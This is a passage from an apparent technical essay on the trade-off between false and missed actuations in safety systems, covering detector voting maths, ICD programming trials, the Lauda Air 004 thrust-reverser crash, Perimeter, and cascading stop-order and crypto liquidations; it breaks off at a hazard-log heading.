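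### A correct signal sent for a wrong reason

The unique signal shows that somebody used the pattern, but not that they had a good reason. In 1972, a solar storm made some US sensors falsely suggest a nuclear explosion. If a commander had believed them and ordered an attack, the crew's signal would have been correct in all 24 events, and the strong link would have opened as designed. Similarly, a signature on a payment order doesn't show that the signer read the invoice correctly. The reason has to be checked separately, for example by asking a second person to look at different evidence before anyone sends the signal.

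Sending the signal also removes a safeguard for as long as the strong link stays open. Spray and Cooper say that the subsystem stops protecting against accidents as soon as the operator inserts the pattern. If the aircraft then broke up on its way to the target, the crew's signal would already have removed this protection, as the missing 28 volts would have done at Goldsboro. The second strong link might not help, because in some weapons it responds to the weapon's trajectory, which an accidental fall can imitate.

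Some bombs reduce this exposure by storing the signal in memory and passing it to the strong link only after release. If the crew call off the attack, they can erase the memory and return with the strong link still locked. But until they erase the memory, the bomb contains a complete copy of the signal, which designers otherwise try to avoid.

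## Balancing false firings against missed ones

A bomber's crew can send a unique signal because they have already decided to attack. When nobody is in the archive at night to make such a decision, the fire-suppression panel has to act on its detector's reading alone, which can be the same for smoke and dust from drilling. A designer can require more evidence before the panel releases the gas, but the system will then usually miss more fires or respond to them later.

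### Thresholds, waiting times and votes

The simplest change is to raise the *threshold*, the reading at which the system acts. Fitting a more sensitive detector has the opposite effect.

A *persistence requirement* makes the system wait until the signal has lasted for a set time. This works well if false signals are shorter than real ones. Suppose drill dust lingers around the detector for 20 seconds on average, and a cloud is equally likely to clear in any given second, however long it has already lasted. The share of clouds that last at least w seconds is then exp(−w/20), so waiting 60 seconds would filter out about 95 per cent of them. A fire that kept producing smoke would still set off the gas, but a minute later.

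Mars Polar Lander had far less time to wait. If its software had required four contact readings in a row instead of two, it would have rejected every false signal in the two leg tests run after the loss. But the fourth reading would have come 30 to 40 milliseconds after a real touchdown, close to the 50-millisecond limit for stopping the engines.

In *voting*, a system uses several detectors, or *channels*, and acts only if enough of them agree. With two channels, the system can act on a signal from either one (written 1oo2, for "one out of two") or wait for both (2oo2). With three, designers often require any two (2oo3).

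### How voting changes both errors

Suppose each channel gives λ false signals a year, independently of the others, and each lasts for a time d. A system with one channel then has λ spurious actuations a year. If either of two channels can trigger the action, the rate doubles to 2λ.

If both channels must agree, a spurious actuation needs two overlapping false signals. If each channel starts λ false signals a year, lasting d years on average, channel B is giving a false signal for a fraction λd of the time. Each year, λ²d of channel A's false signals therefore begin during one of B's. Another λ²d of B's begin during one of A's, so the total is 2λ²d a year. A two-of-three system actuates when false signals overlap in any of its three pairs of channels, so its rate is 6λ²d. These results hold as long as λd is much smaller than one. *Deriving Spurious Trip Rate Formulae* (Ye, 2020) gives the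 same results for safety systems in process plants, with d as the time it takes to repair a faulty channel.

A channel can also fail silently, so that it would give no signal in a fire and nobody would know until the next test. Let u be the yearly rate of such failures and τ (tau) the time between tests. The probability that a channel fails between two tests is about uτ. If it fails, it is dead for half the interval on average, so the probability that it is dead when a fire starts is about uτ/2.

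An either-of-two system fails on demand only if both channels are dead. If each channel goes dead at rate u and is tested at intervals of τ, the probability of this is about (ut)² at time t after a test, which averages (uτ)²/3 over the interval. A both-of-two system fails if either channel is dead, so its average probability of failure is about 2 × uτ/2, or uτ. A two-of-three system fails if any of its three pairs is dead, which gives about 3 × (uτ)²/3, or (uτ)². These are the standard approximations in Lundteigen and Rausand's *Calculation of PFD using RBD*, which assume identical, independent channels tested at the same time.

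In the table below, each channel gives one 8-hour false signal in 10 years and fails silently once in 50 years. Technicians test each channel every year.

| Rule | Spurious actuations a year | Example | Probability of failure on demand | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One channel | λ | 0.1 | uτ/2 | 1 in 100 |
| Either of two | 2λ | 0.2 | (uτ)²/3 | 1 in 7,500 |
| Both of two | 2λ²d | 1.8 × 10⁻⁵ | uτ | 1 in 50 |
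| Two of three | 6λ²d | 5.5 × 10⁻⁵ | (uτ)² | 1 in 2,500 |

With two channels, the designer can reduce only one kind of error. Firing when either channel detects the trigger reduces missed firings but roughly doubles false ones, and requiring both channels to agree does the reverse. Adding a third channel and firing when any two agree reduces both errors, so two-of-three voting is popular where both are serious, even though it needs more equipment.

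The very low spurious rates depend on the channels failing independently. If 5 per cent of each channel's false signals come from a cause that affects all the channels (the beta factor), those shared signals alone cause 0.05 × 0.1, or 0.005, spurious actuations a year. The two-of-three rate rises from about 5.5 × 10⁻⁵ to about 5 × 10⁻³, or from once in 18,000 years to once in 200, which is still 20 times better than one channel. Shared silent failures matter too. In one of Lundteigen and Rausand's examples, they make up 10 per cent of a two-of-three system's silent failures but account for about 87 per cent of its probability of failure on demand.

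The fraction of failures that redundant devices share can differ between false firings and missed ones. Lundteigen and Rausand give the example of a stuck actuator, which can stop a shutdown valve from closing but can't make it close early. In the archive, identical smoke detectors on the same ceiling would all respond to the same dust, so they might share most of their false signals even if they didn't share their silent failures. Pairing a smoke detector with a heat detector would probably help more than adding a third smoke detector.

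The result also depends on how soon somebody notices a false signal. If a channel sticks in the "fire" position and nobody finds out until the yearly test, d averages about six months instead of 8 hours. The two-of-three rate would then be about 0.03 a year, roughly 550 times higher, even with no shared causes. A panel should therefore report a single vote for "fire" to somebody who will investigate it, even though one vote isn't enough to release the gas.

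Voting among detectors does not prevent false firings caused by faults elsewhere in the system. Lundteigen and Rausand add up the false-firing rates of the sensors, the logic and the final elements, so if a cylinder valve opens by itself twice in a century, the whole system fires falsely at least that often.

### When real need is rare

Even a fairly reliable system will produce mostly false firings if the event it waits for is rare enough. Suppose an archive has a fire once in 50 years and its suppression system discharges falsely once in 10. Over a century there would be two fires and ten false discharges, so about 83 per cent of the system's firings would be false, assuming it responded to both fires. With the same equipment but a fire only once in 500 years, the figure would be 98 per cent.

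If the archive has one fire every 50 years, keeping false discharges below 10 per cent of the total would require fewer than one every 450 years. The two-of-three system with a 5 per cent shared cause would miss this target, since about 20 per cent of its discharges would be false.

Aircraft hangars have a similar record. Many have systems that cover the floor with foam, because water does little against a large pool of burning fuel. *Review of Foam Fire Suppression System Discharges in Aircraft Hangars* (Milke, Behera and colleagues, University of Maryland, 2019) covers 174 reports of foam discharges between 2004 and 2019. In 137 of them, or 79 per cent, the discharge was false, and in the other 37 there was a fire.

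That is close to the 83 per cent in the archive example, but it is only a ratio. Milke and colleagues did not count how many hangars had foam systems, so we cannot calculate from their data how often a given system discharges by accident. The reports also came mainly from insurers, who may never hear about a discharge that causes little damage.

For a second report with the same title, Milke, Brondum and colleagues (2021) obtained records from the US military and commercial airlines. From 2004 to 2020, these list 1 discharge due to a fire, 201 accidental ones and 31 with an unknown cause. Even if all 31 were due to fires, 86 per cent of the discharges would have been false. Damage averaged $107,000 in the accidental discharges with a reported figure, against $745,000 in the earlier survey. The earlier average may be higher because the insurers' reports left out many low-cost discharges, and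 private jets may also cost more to repair.

In the first survey, respondents attributed 90 of the 137 accidental discharges to an unexplained "suppression system failure", 11 to mistakes during testing or maintenance, 2 to deliberate activation and only 5 to false alarms from detectors. The other 29 had no known cause. Voting among detectors would therefore have prevented few of the discharges, unless many of the unexplained failures began at a detector. Weather caused 40 of the military and airline discharges.

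None of the 37 fires in the first survey involved a recorded fuel spill, although foam was required because of the risk of fuel fires. The causes included electrical faults, a boiler, a hot glue gun and a jet that crashed into a hangar, and 5 of the fires started outside the hangar bay. Strictly speaking, even these fires may have been incidental triggers. Foam may still have helped put some of them out, and the survey cannot show how much damage the foam prevented.

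The researchers heard of only one pooled fuel fire, through a separate survey by the National Air Transportation Association, whose members operate hangars and which helped fund the 2019 report. Milke and colleagues say in one place that the foam did not discharge in this fire, but elsewhere they seem to count it among the discharges. If it didn't discharge, the foam system failed on demand in the only pooled fuel fire they knew of.

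Fuel spills in hangars seem to be rare. The 2021 report counts 5 among 856 jet fuel spills that the US Coast Guard recorded over almost five years. Another 20 appear under maintenance or defuelling in a hangar but count as spills outside hangars, so the true number may be higher. The 2022 edition of NFPA 409, the US standard for hangars, changed its guidelines on foam, according to AviationPros' *NFPA 409 and Fire Suppression in 2023* (2023).

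### A trial of defibrillators that wait

An implantable cardioverter-defibrillator (ICD) is a small device under the skin with a wire into the heart. It is meant to stop dangerous rhythms that begin in the ventricles, the heart's main pumping chambers. The worst of these, ventricular fibrillation, kills within minutes if untreated. The ICD measures the heart rate continuously and acts if the rate stays above a threshold for a set time. It can try a rapid burst of small pulses, called *antitachycardia pacing*, or give a strong electric shock.

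Less dangerous rhythms that begin in the upper chambers can also make the heart beat fast enough to set off the device. Doctors call the device's response to these rhythms *inappropriate therapy*. The equivalent term for other systems is spurious actuation.

The MADIT-RIT trial, reported by Moss, Schuger and colleagues in *Reduction in Inappropriate Therapy and Mortality through ICD Programming* (2012), tested whether implanted defibrillators would do better if they were set to require more evidence before firing. The researchers randomly assigned 1,500 patients, who were at high risk of a dangerous heart rhythm but had not yet had one, to conventional settings, a higher threshold or a longer wait. They followed the patients for 1.4 years on average.

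| Group | Patients | When the device acted (beats per minute) | Inappropriate therapy | Appropriate therapy | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional | 514 | 170–199 for 2.5 seconds, or 200 and above for 1 second | 20% | 22% | 34 (6.6%) |
| High-rate | 500 | 200 and above for 2.5 seconds | 4% | 9% | 16 (3.2%) |
| Delayed | 486 | 170–199 for 60 seconds, 200–249 for 12 seconds, or 250 and above for 2.5 seconds | 5% | 6% | 21 (4.3%) |

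Both changes cut the risk of inappropriate therapy by more than three quarters. The risk of death was 55 per cent lower in the high-rate group than in the conventional group (95 per cent confidence interval, 15 to 76 per cent). It was 44 per cent lower in the delayed group, but the interval ran from a 70 per cent reduction to a 2 per cent increase, so that difference could be due to chance.

Appropriate therapy also fell, but the patients who went without it did not die more often, so many of the conventional group's "appropriate" treatments were probably unnecessary. A device can correctly identify a fast ventricular rhythm and still treat it unnecessarily, because these rhythms often stop without help. *State of the art of ICD programming*, a review article, describes an earlier trial in which 34 per cent of the fast rhythms that devices detected in one group ended during the roughly 3.3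 seconds it took to charge for a shock. *Wearing Protection or Wearing Assumptions?*, a review from October 2026, therefore warns against counting each successful treatment as a life saved.

It is less clear why fewer patients died. The treatments themselves may do harm. The American College of Cardiology's *Multicenter Automatic Defibrillator Implantation Trial–Reduce Inappropriate Therapy* (2012) suggests that even pacing may have bad effects, but calls the results "hypothesis generating". *Implantable Cardioverter Defibrillator Tachycardia Therapies*, another review, describes a pooled analysis of 2,135 patients that linked shocks to a 20 per cent increase in mortality but found no similar link for pacing. The link with shocks is hard to interpret because patients with sicker hearts are likely to need more shocks and to die sooner anyway. Ruwald, Schuger and colleagues also considered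 the cause "incompletely evaluated" in *Mortality Reduction In Relation To ICD Programming In MADIT-RIT*. The whole trial had only 71 deaths, and its main outcome was inappropriate therapy, so the evidence that waiting prevents false firings is much stronger than the evidence that it saves lives.

Other studies mostly support longer waits. PREPARE, a non-randomised study that began before MADIT-RIT, required a rate of at least 182 beats per minute for 30 out of 40 beats. In the first year, 9 per cent of its patients had a shock, compared with 17 per cent of the comparison group. The later ADVANCE III trial compared 30 out of 40 beats with 18 out of 24. At 200 beats per minute, 30 beats take 9 seconds and 18 take 5.4. According to *Optimal Strategies to Reduce Inappropriate Implantable Cardioverter-defibrillator Shocks*, the longer wait reduced inappropriate shocks without increasing fainting,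 and doctors can reasonably use the settings from either trial. *Implantable Cardioverter Defibrillator Tachycardia Therapies* reports that meta-analyses of three randomised trials found lower mortality without an increase in fainting.

A higher threshold also did well in the Very-High-Rate Registry, which followed more than 500 patients whose devices acted only above 220 beats per minute. *The Defibrillation Conundrum* reports an inappropriate therapy rate of 2 per cent a year in the registry and no deaths that the researchers attributed to the settings. However, the registry had no randomly chosen comparison group.

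Bruce Wilkoff, a cardiologist at the Cleveland Clinic, recommended waiting for certainty but accepted that this would cause "systematic underdetection of some important arrhythmias", as Stuart reported in *AHA*. Case reports describe patients whose slower ventricular rhythms went undetected until they developed heart failure or acute liver failure. Okubo, Matsuzaki and colleagues (2024), in *Utility of using far‐field R‐wave signals in the detection of fatal ventricular arrhythmia*, warn that delayed settings may make a device more likely to miss ventricular fibrillation, because its electrical signals can be too weak for the device to count every beat. They describe software that adds a second electrical view of the heart when this happens, which reduces missed cases without shortening the wait for every patient.

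The newer settings have not eliminated false shocks either. In the PRAETORIAN trial, about 10 per cent of patients had an inappropriate shock within one year and about 15 per cent within five, according to *Long-Term Complications Related to Cardiac Implantable Electronic Devices*.

### Where waiting would do harm

The defibrillator result depends on facts about hearts. Many fast rhythms stop by themselves, most patients can tolerate one for a few more seconds, and a shock can hurt them. The device also keeps measuring while it waits and responds soonest to the fastest rhythms, which are the most likely to kill.

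A fuel fire under an aircraft is different, because it spreads quickly and seldom goes out by itself. SERDP-ESTCP, a pair of US Defense Department research programmes, warns that fire can severely damage many modern airframes in less than a minute. The aircraft could therefore be lost during a 60-second wait, which was safe for a heart at 180 beats per minute. An airbag has only a small fraction of a second to deploy. The result could also have been different for heart patients who had already survived a dangerous rhythm, because those in MADIT-RIT had no history of one, but the reviews cite a separate study that found longer waits and higher thresholds safe for such patients.

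Before adding a wait, a designer should find out how long false signals last, how quickly the harm grows, and how often a real demand ends by itself. In the hangars, a real demand probably almost never ends by itself, and many of the false discharges seem to come from equipment faults that a wait would not filter out.

### Minimising harm or capping false firings

One way to set the balance is to choose whatever causes the least expected harm. Let F be the harm from a false firing, M the harm from a missed demand, and q the probability, given the evidence so far, that the need is real. Acting has an expected harm of (1 − q)F and holding back has one of qM, so the system should act when

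q > F/(F + M)

If a missed fire is 99 times as bad as a false discharge, the archive should release the gas as soon as a fire is more than 1 per cent likely. Most of its discharges might then be false even though the setting is right. A high share of false discharges, like the one in the hangars, therefore does not prove that a system is badly adjusted.

In the 2019 hangar survey, foam systems discharged accidentally 3.7 times for each discharge in a fire, and an accidental discharge did $745,000 of damage on average. The foam was therefore worth having only if it prevented at least $2.8 million of damage per fire. The military and airline records list 201 accidental discharges at $107,000 each, or about $21.5 million in total, and a single discharge in a known fire. The foam could still be worth having at that rate, because one fire could destroy a fighter jet worth several times as much.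 Neither figure includes injuries or the cost of cleaning up the foam, some of which contains chemicals that persist in soil and drinking water.

The main weakness of this method is that M and the rate of real demands are often guesses. If the only evidence is one doubtful report of a fuel fire in a hangar, an engineer could defend almost any value for the damage that foam prevents. A manufacturer or insurer who prefers a particular setting could choose a value of M that justifies it.

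Adding up the harm also hides who suffers it. In the archive, the town benefits from saving its deeds, but a false discharge could kill an archivist working late, and no number of saved papers would make up for that death.

The alternative is to set a fixed limit on false firings. Ye explains that IEC 61511, the international safety standard for process plants, requires designers to specify a "maximum allowable spurious trip rate" for each safety function. The fuze standard is much stricter, allowing at most one accidental arming in a million before launch. An outsider can check a design against such a limit without having to agree on how much a missed demand matters.

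A ceiling also helps to prevent missed demands that the simple calculation leaves out. Ye warns that frequent false trips reduce operators' trust in a safety system, which may lead them to bypass it. Suppose the archive's staff grow tired of false discharges and leave the lockout valve shut one night in ten. Even if the equipment fails only once in 100 demands, the system will miss about 11 night fires in 100. A more sensitive detector could therefore make the archive less safe from fire by causing more false discharges. An expected-harm calculation could in principle include this effect, but the designer would have to predict how annoyed the staff would become.

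A ceiling on false firings needs a matching limit on failures to fire when needed, because a system that never fires would meet any ceiling. The ceiling's value can also be arbitrary. If a regulator allowed each archive one false discharge of its fire-suppression gas in 200 years, a country with 1,000 archives would still have about five a year. Limiting the false share of firings instead would be worse, because that share rises when there are fewer real fires. A town that made its archive less likely to catch fire could then break the rule without changing the gas system.

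The choice between minimising expected harm and capping false firings should depend mainly on who is at risk. With a defibrillator, the same patient suffers from a false shock or a missed rhythm, so minimising expected harm makes sense, and a trial that counts deaths measures much of what matters. The archive should first have a limit on false discharges, because one can kill somebody who gains nothing from the system. The town can then minimise expected harm within that limit. A hangar fire mostly threatens insured property, which favours minimising expected harm, but both Maryland reports include a death from a foam discharge when there was no known fire. Hangar owners therefore also need a strict limit on false discharges while people are inside, even if they accept more when the building is empty.

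## Choosing the safe state and limiting the damage

The archive's panel can distinguish smoke from dust only while it has a reading from the detector. The designer has to decide in advance what the panel should do if it loses that reading, for example because a mouse chews through the detector's wire. The panel can *act* by releasing the gas, *hold* by staying armed and waiting for the reading to return, or *disarm* so that nothing releases the gas until somebody repairs the wire.

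### Act, hold or disarm

The spring-closed shutdown valve performs its triggered action when it loses power, because staying open could feed a fire with fuel, but a munition that fails should not perform its own. Under a US military specification reproduced by Integrated Publishing, a failed, missing or wrongly assembled part should, as far as feasible, leave the munition unable to arm, stay armed or explode. A munition that fails after arming should therefore disarm rather than stay in its current state.

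The specification also covers the indicator that shows whether the munition is armed. If the indicator fails, it must not show "safe" when the munition isn't, because somebody might then pick the munition up.

| System | What it loses | Response | Cost if the response is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spring-closed shutdown valve | Power | Acts (closes) | Lost production |
| Railway signal arm | Its control cable | Acts (drops to "stop") | Delayed trains |
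| Motor-operated valve | Power | Holds (stays where it is) | A valve stuck in the wrong position |
| Munition | A working part | Disarms | A dud |

A dud can still be dangerous to whoever finds it. A similar standard for ignition systems, reproduced by Integrated Publishing (2015), requires features that help disposal teams make a dud safe to handle or destroy it where it lies. Where practical, the team should also be able to tell whether the dud is armed.

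Losing a signal can be evidence that the system needs to act, since a fire might burn through the detector's wire. Suppose the archive's wire breaks once every two years for ordinary reasons, a fire starts once every 50 years, and one fire in ten destroys the wire before the detector gives a high reading. Fires then break the wire once every 500 years, so they cause only about 0.4 per cent of breaks. That is below the 1 per cent threshold calculated earlier for the archive, so the panel should not act on a broken wire. The answer could be different in a refinery where the wires run past the places where fires are most likely to start.

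A panel that disarms should also sound a fault alarm. Otherwise the archive could go unprotected for months without anybody knowing.

### A thrust reverser that opened in flight

The safe state can change during a single journey. A jet engine's thrust reverser should stay shut in flight, but after landing it redirects some of the engine's airflow forwards to slow the aircraft, which helps most on wet or icy runways.

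On 26 May 1991 Lauda Air flight 004, a Boeing 767, left Bangkok for Vienna. According to the *Lauda Air B767 Accident Report* (1993) by Thailand's Aircraft Accident Investigation Committee, the crew began discussing an alert about a valve in the left engine's reverser system nearly six minutes into the flight. Their handbook required no action. Nine minutes later, at about 24,700 feet, the co-pilot said the reverser had deployed. The cockpit recording ended 29 seconds later as the aircraft broke up, and all 223 people on board died.

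FAA's *Boeing 767-300ER*, the US aviation regulator's account of the crash, describes two valves meant to keep the thrust reverser from opening in flight. An isolation valve kept hydraulic pressure away from the reverser. A spring held the second valve in a position that directed any pressure towards closing the reverser, unless an electrical signal moved the valve. The reverser could open under hydraulic power only if both valves moved.

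But the reverser also needed hydraulic pressure to return to its safe state. If sensors detected that it had slipped slightly open, an automatic system opened the isolation valve to let the pressure push it shut. While that valve was open, only the second valve prevented the pressure from opening the reverser. A spring-closed shutdown valve doesn't have this weakness because it needs no power to reach its safe state.

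The investigators found that a hot short between wires could briefly move the second valve the wrong way while the automatic system was working. Wires for both locks also ran through the same bundles, so one damaged bundle might have defeated both. Certain hydraulic failures could also have opened the reverser, and the investigators could not identify which fault did. Mechanics had worked on the left reverser 13 times since the previous August, most recently the day before the crash, because fault messages kept coming back.

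The regulator and the industry had also misjudged what an open reverser would do. Crews had reported more than 100 deployments in flight on various large aircraft, none of which led to a loss of control. Boeing had tested one on a 767 at 220 knots with the engine idling, and the aircraft landed safely. But the 767's engines sit almost in front of the wings instead of well below them, so at high speed and power the reversed air disrupted the flow over the left wing and reduced its lift, by about 25 per cent in the investigators' simulation. The pilots would have had four to six seconds to apply full corrective controls.

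A task force later judged that some aircraft with tail-mounted engines could survive a thrust reverser deploying in flight, but most large twin-engined aircraft could not. An engineer who relied on the earlier record would have treated an open reverser as a nuisance.

In August 1991 the FAA told airlines to deactivate the reversers on their 767s, which made the aircraft harder to stop on a slippery runway. In October it let airlines reactivate the reversers on the type of engine involved in the crash, once they had fitted another isolation valve and better protection against short circuits. The Thai investigators thought these changes would prevent a deployment in flight even after several failures. FAA's *AD94 12 10* (1994) still required a third lock, the *sync lock*, and periodic checks that it worked. The FAA also accepted a longer landing run in order to keep a doubtful reverser shut.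 One of its rules on these locks let an aircraft fly with one reverser out of use, as long as none of its sync locks was unlocked.

### When silence is the trigger

Some systems treat the loss of a signal as the trigger. A *dead man's switch* acts when a person stops doing something. Many lawnmowers have a lever that the user must hold down, and the engine stops when the user lets go. Someone who has fainted couldn't press a stop button. The main argument for acting on a lost signal is that the event that makes action necessary may also disable the person or link that would report it.

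When a drone loses its radio link, its lost-link routine may make it hover, land or fly back to where it took off. Hovering gives the link time to recover, but only until the battery runs down. Flying back usually works, but if the pilot launched the drone from a boat that has since moved, it will return to open water.

The Soviet Union applied the idea to nuclear war with a system called Perimeter, which entered service in the mid-1980s. Public descriptions of it, which come mostly from former Soviet officers and Western researchers who interviewed them, differ in detail. In the usual version, leaders would switch the system on during a crisis. It would then monitor Soviet territory for signs of nuclear explosions, such as light, radiation and ground shock, and check whether the links to the high command still worked. If it detected explosions and the links were dead, officers in a deep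 bunker could launch rockets that broadcast orders to the surviving nuclear missiles. It is disputed whether any version could have acted without those officers.

The argument for Perimeter is that it could have made a hasty launch less likely. A leader who sees a doubtful warning of attack has only minutes to respond, and may launch for fear of being killed before giving the order. If retaliation would happen anyway, the leader can wait to see whether the warning is real. But broken communication links would have moved Perimeter closer to a launch. US bombers followed the opposite rule during the Cold War. After receiving an attack order, they were to wait outside Soviet airspace and go on only if they received a second order, so a broken radio would have stopped their attack.

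The obvious objection is that an outage can look exactly like the awaited event. Designers have three main replies, and each has a cost.

Designers can reduce false triggers by making the system wait longer after it loses contact. Suppose a link fails 100 times a year and an outage lasts ten minutes on average, with the same chance of ending in any given minute. About one outage in 400 would then last an hour, so a system that waited an hour would fire falsely about once in four years. Waiting two hours would reduce this to about once in 1,600 years. That second figure is probably far too optimistic, because some real outages last much longer. A broken undersea cable, for example, can take weeks to repair. Waiting can also defeat the purpose of the system, as it would for a lawnmower that has to stop when its user faints.

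Designers can require a second condition before a lost link triggers the action. If the link fails for an hour ten times a year and an explosion sensor gives one hour-long false alarm a year, the two will overlap about once in 440 years, assuming they are independent. But an earthquake can cut cables and shake ground sensors at the same time. If that happened once in 50 years, it would cause most of the false firings. A radiation sensor would be a better second condition than a ground sensor, but it might miss a distant attack.

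They can also ask a person to confirm. Somebody in the bunker might notice that the silence began during a storm, or refuse to launch. But that person has to survive and may have no evidence beyond the same dead links and sensor readings.

On the usual account, Perimeter had the second and third of these safeguards and a short exposure time. These safeguards would have been weakest when leaders were most likely to switch it on, because in a crisis officers expect an attack and may mistake an outage for one. Acting on silence is also much harder to defend for a missile, which nobody can recall, than for a lawnmower, which somebody can restart.

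### Measures that assume a false firing will happen

Some false firings will get past every safeguard, so designers also limit the harm that each can do.

With *staged action*, the system takes mild steps first. The archive's panel could sound an alarm at a low reading, shut off the ventilation at a higher one, and release the gas only if the reading kept rising. The delay would give a real fire longer to grow. Releasing the gas in two halves would be a bad idea, because the first half would produce only about half the intended 34 per cent concentration, which might not put out the fire but could still kill anyone in the room.

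A *delay with a cancel button* gives people time to intervene. Suppose that in a century the archive has ten false alarms and two fires, and somebody is there each time. If they cancel eight in ten false alarms and mistakenly cancel one in ten real ones, the button on average prevents eight false discharges and causes 0.2 missed fires. When the room is empty at night, the button does nothing and the delay gives a fire more time to grow. The button is still worth having because it works when somebody is in the room and can reach it, which is also when a discharge could kill someone.

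*Limits on size and rate* cap the damage a fault can do before somebody notices it. If a payment program can send at most £50,000 an hour and staff discover a fault after three hours, the loss is at most £150,000. Even a generous limit would have prevented most of Knight Capital's loss. But this program would take eight hours to send a genuine payroll of £400,000. Staff would want a way to override the limit, and if they used the override every month, they might leave it on.

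*Reversibility* lets somebody undo the action. For example, a program can move files to a bin for 30 days instead of deleting them at once. This helps only if somebody notices the mistake within those 30 days. If the files contain stolen customer records that need to be erased urgently, the delay prolongs the harm.

These measures can also reduce missed firings. Under the rule q > F/(F + M), a system should act on weaker evidence when a false firing does less harm. If a missed demand is nine times as bad as a false firing, the system should act when the probability that the action is needed is more than 10 per cent. If an undo period cuts the harm from a false firing by three quarters, that threshold falls to about 2.7 per cent. This holds only if the measure doesn't make the action much less effective when it is needed.

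### Many stop orders, one falling market

A limit on each system may not help when thousands of separate systems respond to the same event. For example, an investor can place a *stop order* to sell a share if its price falls to a set level. At that level, the order usually becomes a *market order*, which sells at whatever price buyers offer. This is reasonable protection for one investor, but each sale can push the price low enough to trigger another investor's order.

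On 24 August 2015, US shares fell sharply around the market's opening. The SEC's *Equity Market Volatility on August 24, 2015* (2015) reports that before trading began at 9:30, a large fund that tracks the S&P 500 index was down more than 5 per cent. In the first 15 minutes, more than a fifth of the companies in that index traded over 10 per cent below their previous close, according to the CFA Institute's *Did Investor Stop Orders or Liquidity Disincentives Cause Aug ’15 Flash Crash?* (2016).

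New York Stock Exchange data in *Strengthening U.S. equity market structure to better address extreme volatility* (Wilson, Pearson and colleagues, 2016) show that market orders in the first half hour traded about 6.5 times as many shares as in an average July session. Meanwhile, the number of shares on offer or wanted at the best available prices fell by 35 per cent for the exchange's top 100 shares and by 79 per cent for the S&P 500 fund. Some firms that normally stand ready to buy said their own automatic risk limits had restricted them. Falling prices therefore made some protective systems sell and others stop buying.

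Investors who used stop orders could lose much more than they expected. InvestmentNews' *SEC report revisits sting of unsolved Aug. 24 market slide* describes an adviser whose orders should have limited losses to 15 per cent but sold at losses of about 30 per cent.

Stop orders probably made the fall worse, but nobody has published a figure for how much. Wilson and colleagues think that many of the market orders began as stop orders, but brokers often hold stop orders themselves and send the exchange only the resulting market order. Markets Media's *industry seeks to short stop orders* notes that the regulator's study did not identify where the extra market orders came from.

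The New York Stock Exchange decided to stop accepting stop orders. This would not remove the hazard by itself, because brokers could still hold the orders and send in market orders when the stop price was reached. An investor can instead add a minimum price to the order, which prevents a sale at a 30 per cent loss. But if the price jumps below the minimum and keeps falling, the order is not filled when it is needed and the investor still owns the shares.

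Automatic trading pauses also had mixed effects. Of the 1,278 pauses that day, 1,058 affected just 327 exchange-traded products, mostly funds that trade like shares. Wilson and colleagues say that the pauses protected investors from some very bad prices, but that so many in quick succession made it harder for prices to recover.

### Forced sales of crypto in October 2025

Traders in crypto "perpetual futures" can bet many times their deposit on price changes. Chitra (2025), in *Autodeleveraging*, gives the example of a trader who deposits $1,000 to bet $10,000 on a rising price. A 10 per cent fall would use up the deposit, so the exchange might close the bet at 9 per cent, which is called *liquidation*. If the price drops so fast that the exchange can close the bet only at 12 per cent, the loss is $1,200, and somebody else has to cover the $200 beyond the deposit.

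On 10 October 2025, a record $19 billion of such positions disappeared, according to Bloomberg Government's *Binance Founder Zhao Denies Crypto Market Crash Accusations* (2026). The best evidence comes from Hyperliquid, an exchange that makes its records public. In *Autodeleveraging as Online Learning* (2026), Chitra, Thogiti and colleagues count $2.10 billion of liquidations there between 21:16 and 21:27 UTC.

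Those liquidations could have been a chain reaction, in which each forced sale lowered the price and caused more. Or one large fall could have triggered most of them directly. Garcia Seuma (2026), in *Measuring the engine of a liquidation cascade*, tried to distinguish the two by estimating the *branching ratio* λ, the dollars of further forced sales that each dollar of forced sales causes. If the first fall forces sales worth V, these cause another λV, then λ²V, and so on. When λ is below 1, the total is

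V + λV + λ²V + … = V/(1 − λ)

Garcia Seuma puts λ at about 0.1 to 0.2. At 0.2, $100 million of initial forced sales would grow to only $125 million in total. On this estimate, the first fall in prices was enough to close most of the positions, and 88 per cent of the forced selling took place within half an hour.

The estimate comes from one researcher's preprint about one exchange, Hyperliquid. Prices there move with those on other exchanges, so its forced sales may have caused forced sales elsewhere that the estimate leaves out. One of the three methods counts everything in the first half hour as the initial shock, which would hide any chain reaction during that time. Another method, based on how far sales moved the price, gives about 0.2 for the same half hour, so the conclusion doesn't depend on that assumption alone.

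A damage-limiting measure may also have helped keep the ratio low. Hyperliquid's backstop absorbed more than 63 per cent of the forced sales by value, so those sales did not reach the open market and push the price down further. In the worst minute, it absorbed $576 million out of $641 million.

The exchange also used *autodeleveraging*, which closes the positions of profitable traders to cover other traders' losses. Exchanges designed this as a last resort to use once, but Chitra and colleagues count about 16 rounds that evening. Chitra estimates that these rounds took between $45.0 million and $51.7 million more from profitable traders than necessary.

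*Where does the criticality live?* (2026) notes that Binance, a larger exchange, no longer publishes records of individual liquidations, so outsiders cannot check it in the same way. Binance's *Statement on Recent Market Volatility and Latest Developments in User Protection Measures* says that forced liquidations were a fairly small share of its trading, and admits that some parts of its platform failed briefly after 21:18 UTC. Binance paid users about $283 million and then promised another $300 million, according to Bloomberg Government's *Binance Raises Compensation for Customers Liquidated in Selloff* (2025). The payments made up for some of the losses, but only after the exchange had closed the positions.

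Traders know the price at which their own positions will close, but the danger depends on how many other positions will close near that price. On Hyperliquid, anybody can in principle add up the positions that a 10 per cent fall would liquidate. Garcia Seuma suggests that this total might help to explain how severe a crash becomes, but has not tested the idea. Nobody could have calculated a complete total for US shares in August 2015, because separate brokers held many of the stop orders.

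## Recording hazards before and after they cause harm

The stop orders that fired in August 2015 had been waiting in brokers' systems, but nobody had a list of them all. People can disarm a waiting action only if they know about it, and most accident records begin only after something has happened.

A *hazard log* lists known hazards with their safeguards, owners and status. People start it before any harm occurs. An *actuation report* describes one occasion when a system fired. An *incident database* collects accounts of harmful events from many organisations, mostly taken from news stories and other public reports.

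The archive could appear in all three kinds of record. In March an engineer notes in the town's log that the caretaker may forget to shut the lockout valve. In June dust sets off the gas at night, and the town reports a false discharge. In July a newspaper covers the discharge, and the story goes into a database. Only the log entry was written early enough to help prevent the discharge, but the log contains only hazards that somebody thought of. The report shows that dust can set off this system, and the database may show that the same thing has happened elsewhere. Neither the report nor the database will include another archive where the valve has stood open all year without any smoke or dust.

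### What goes into a hazard log

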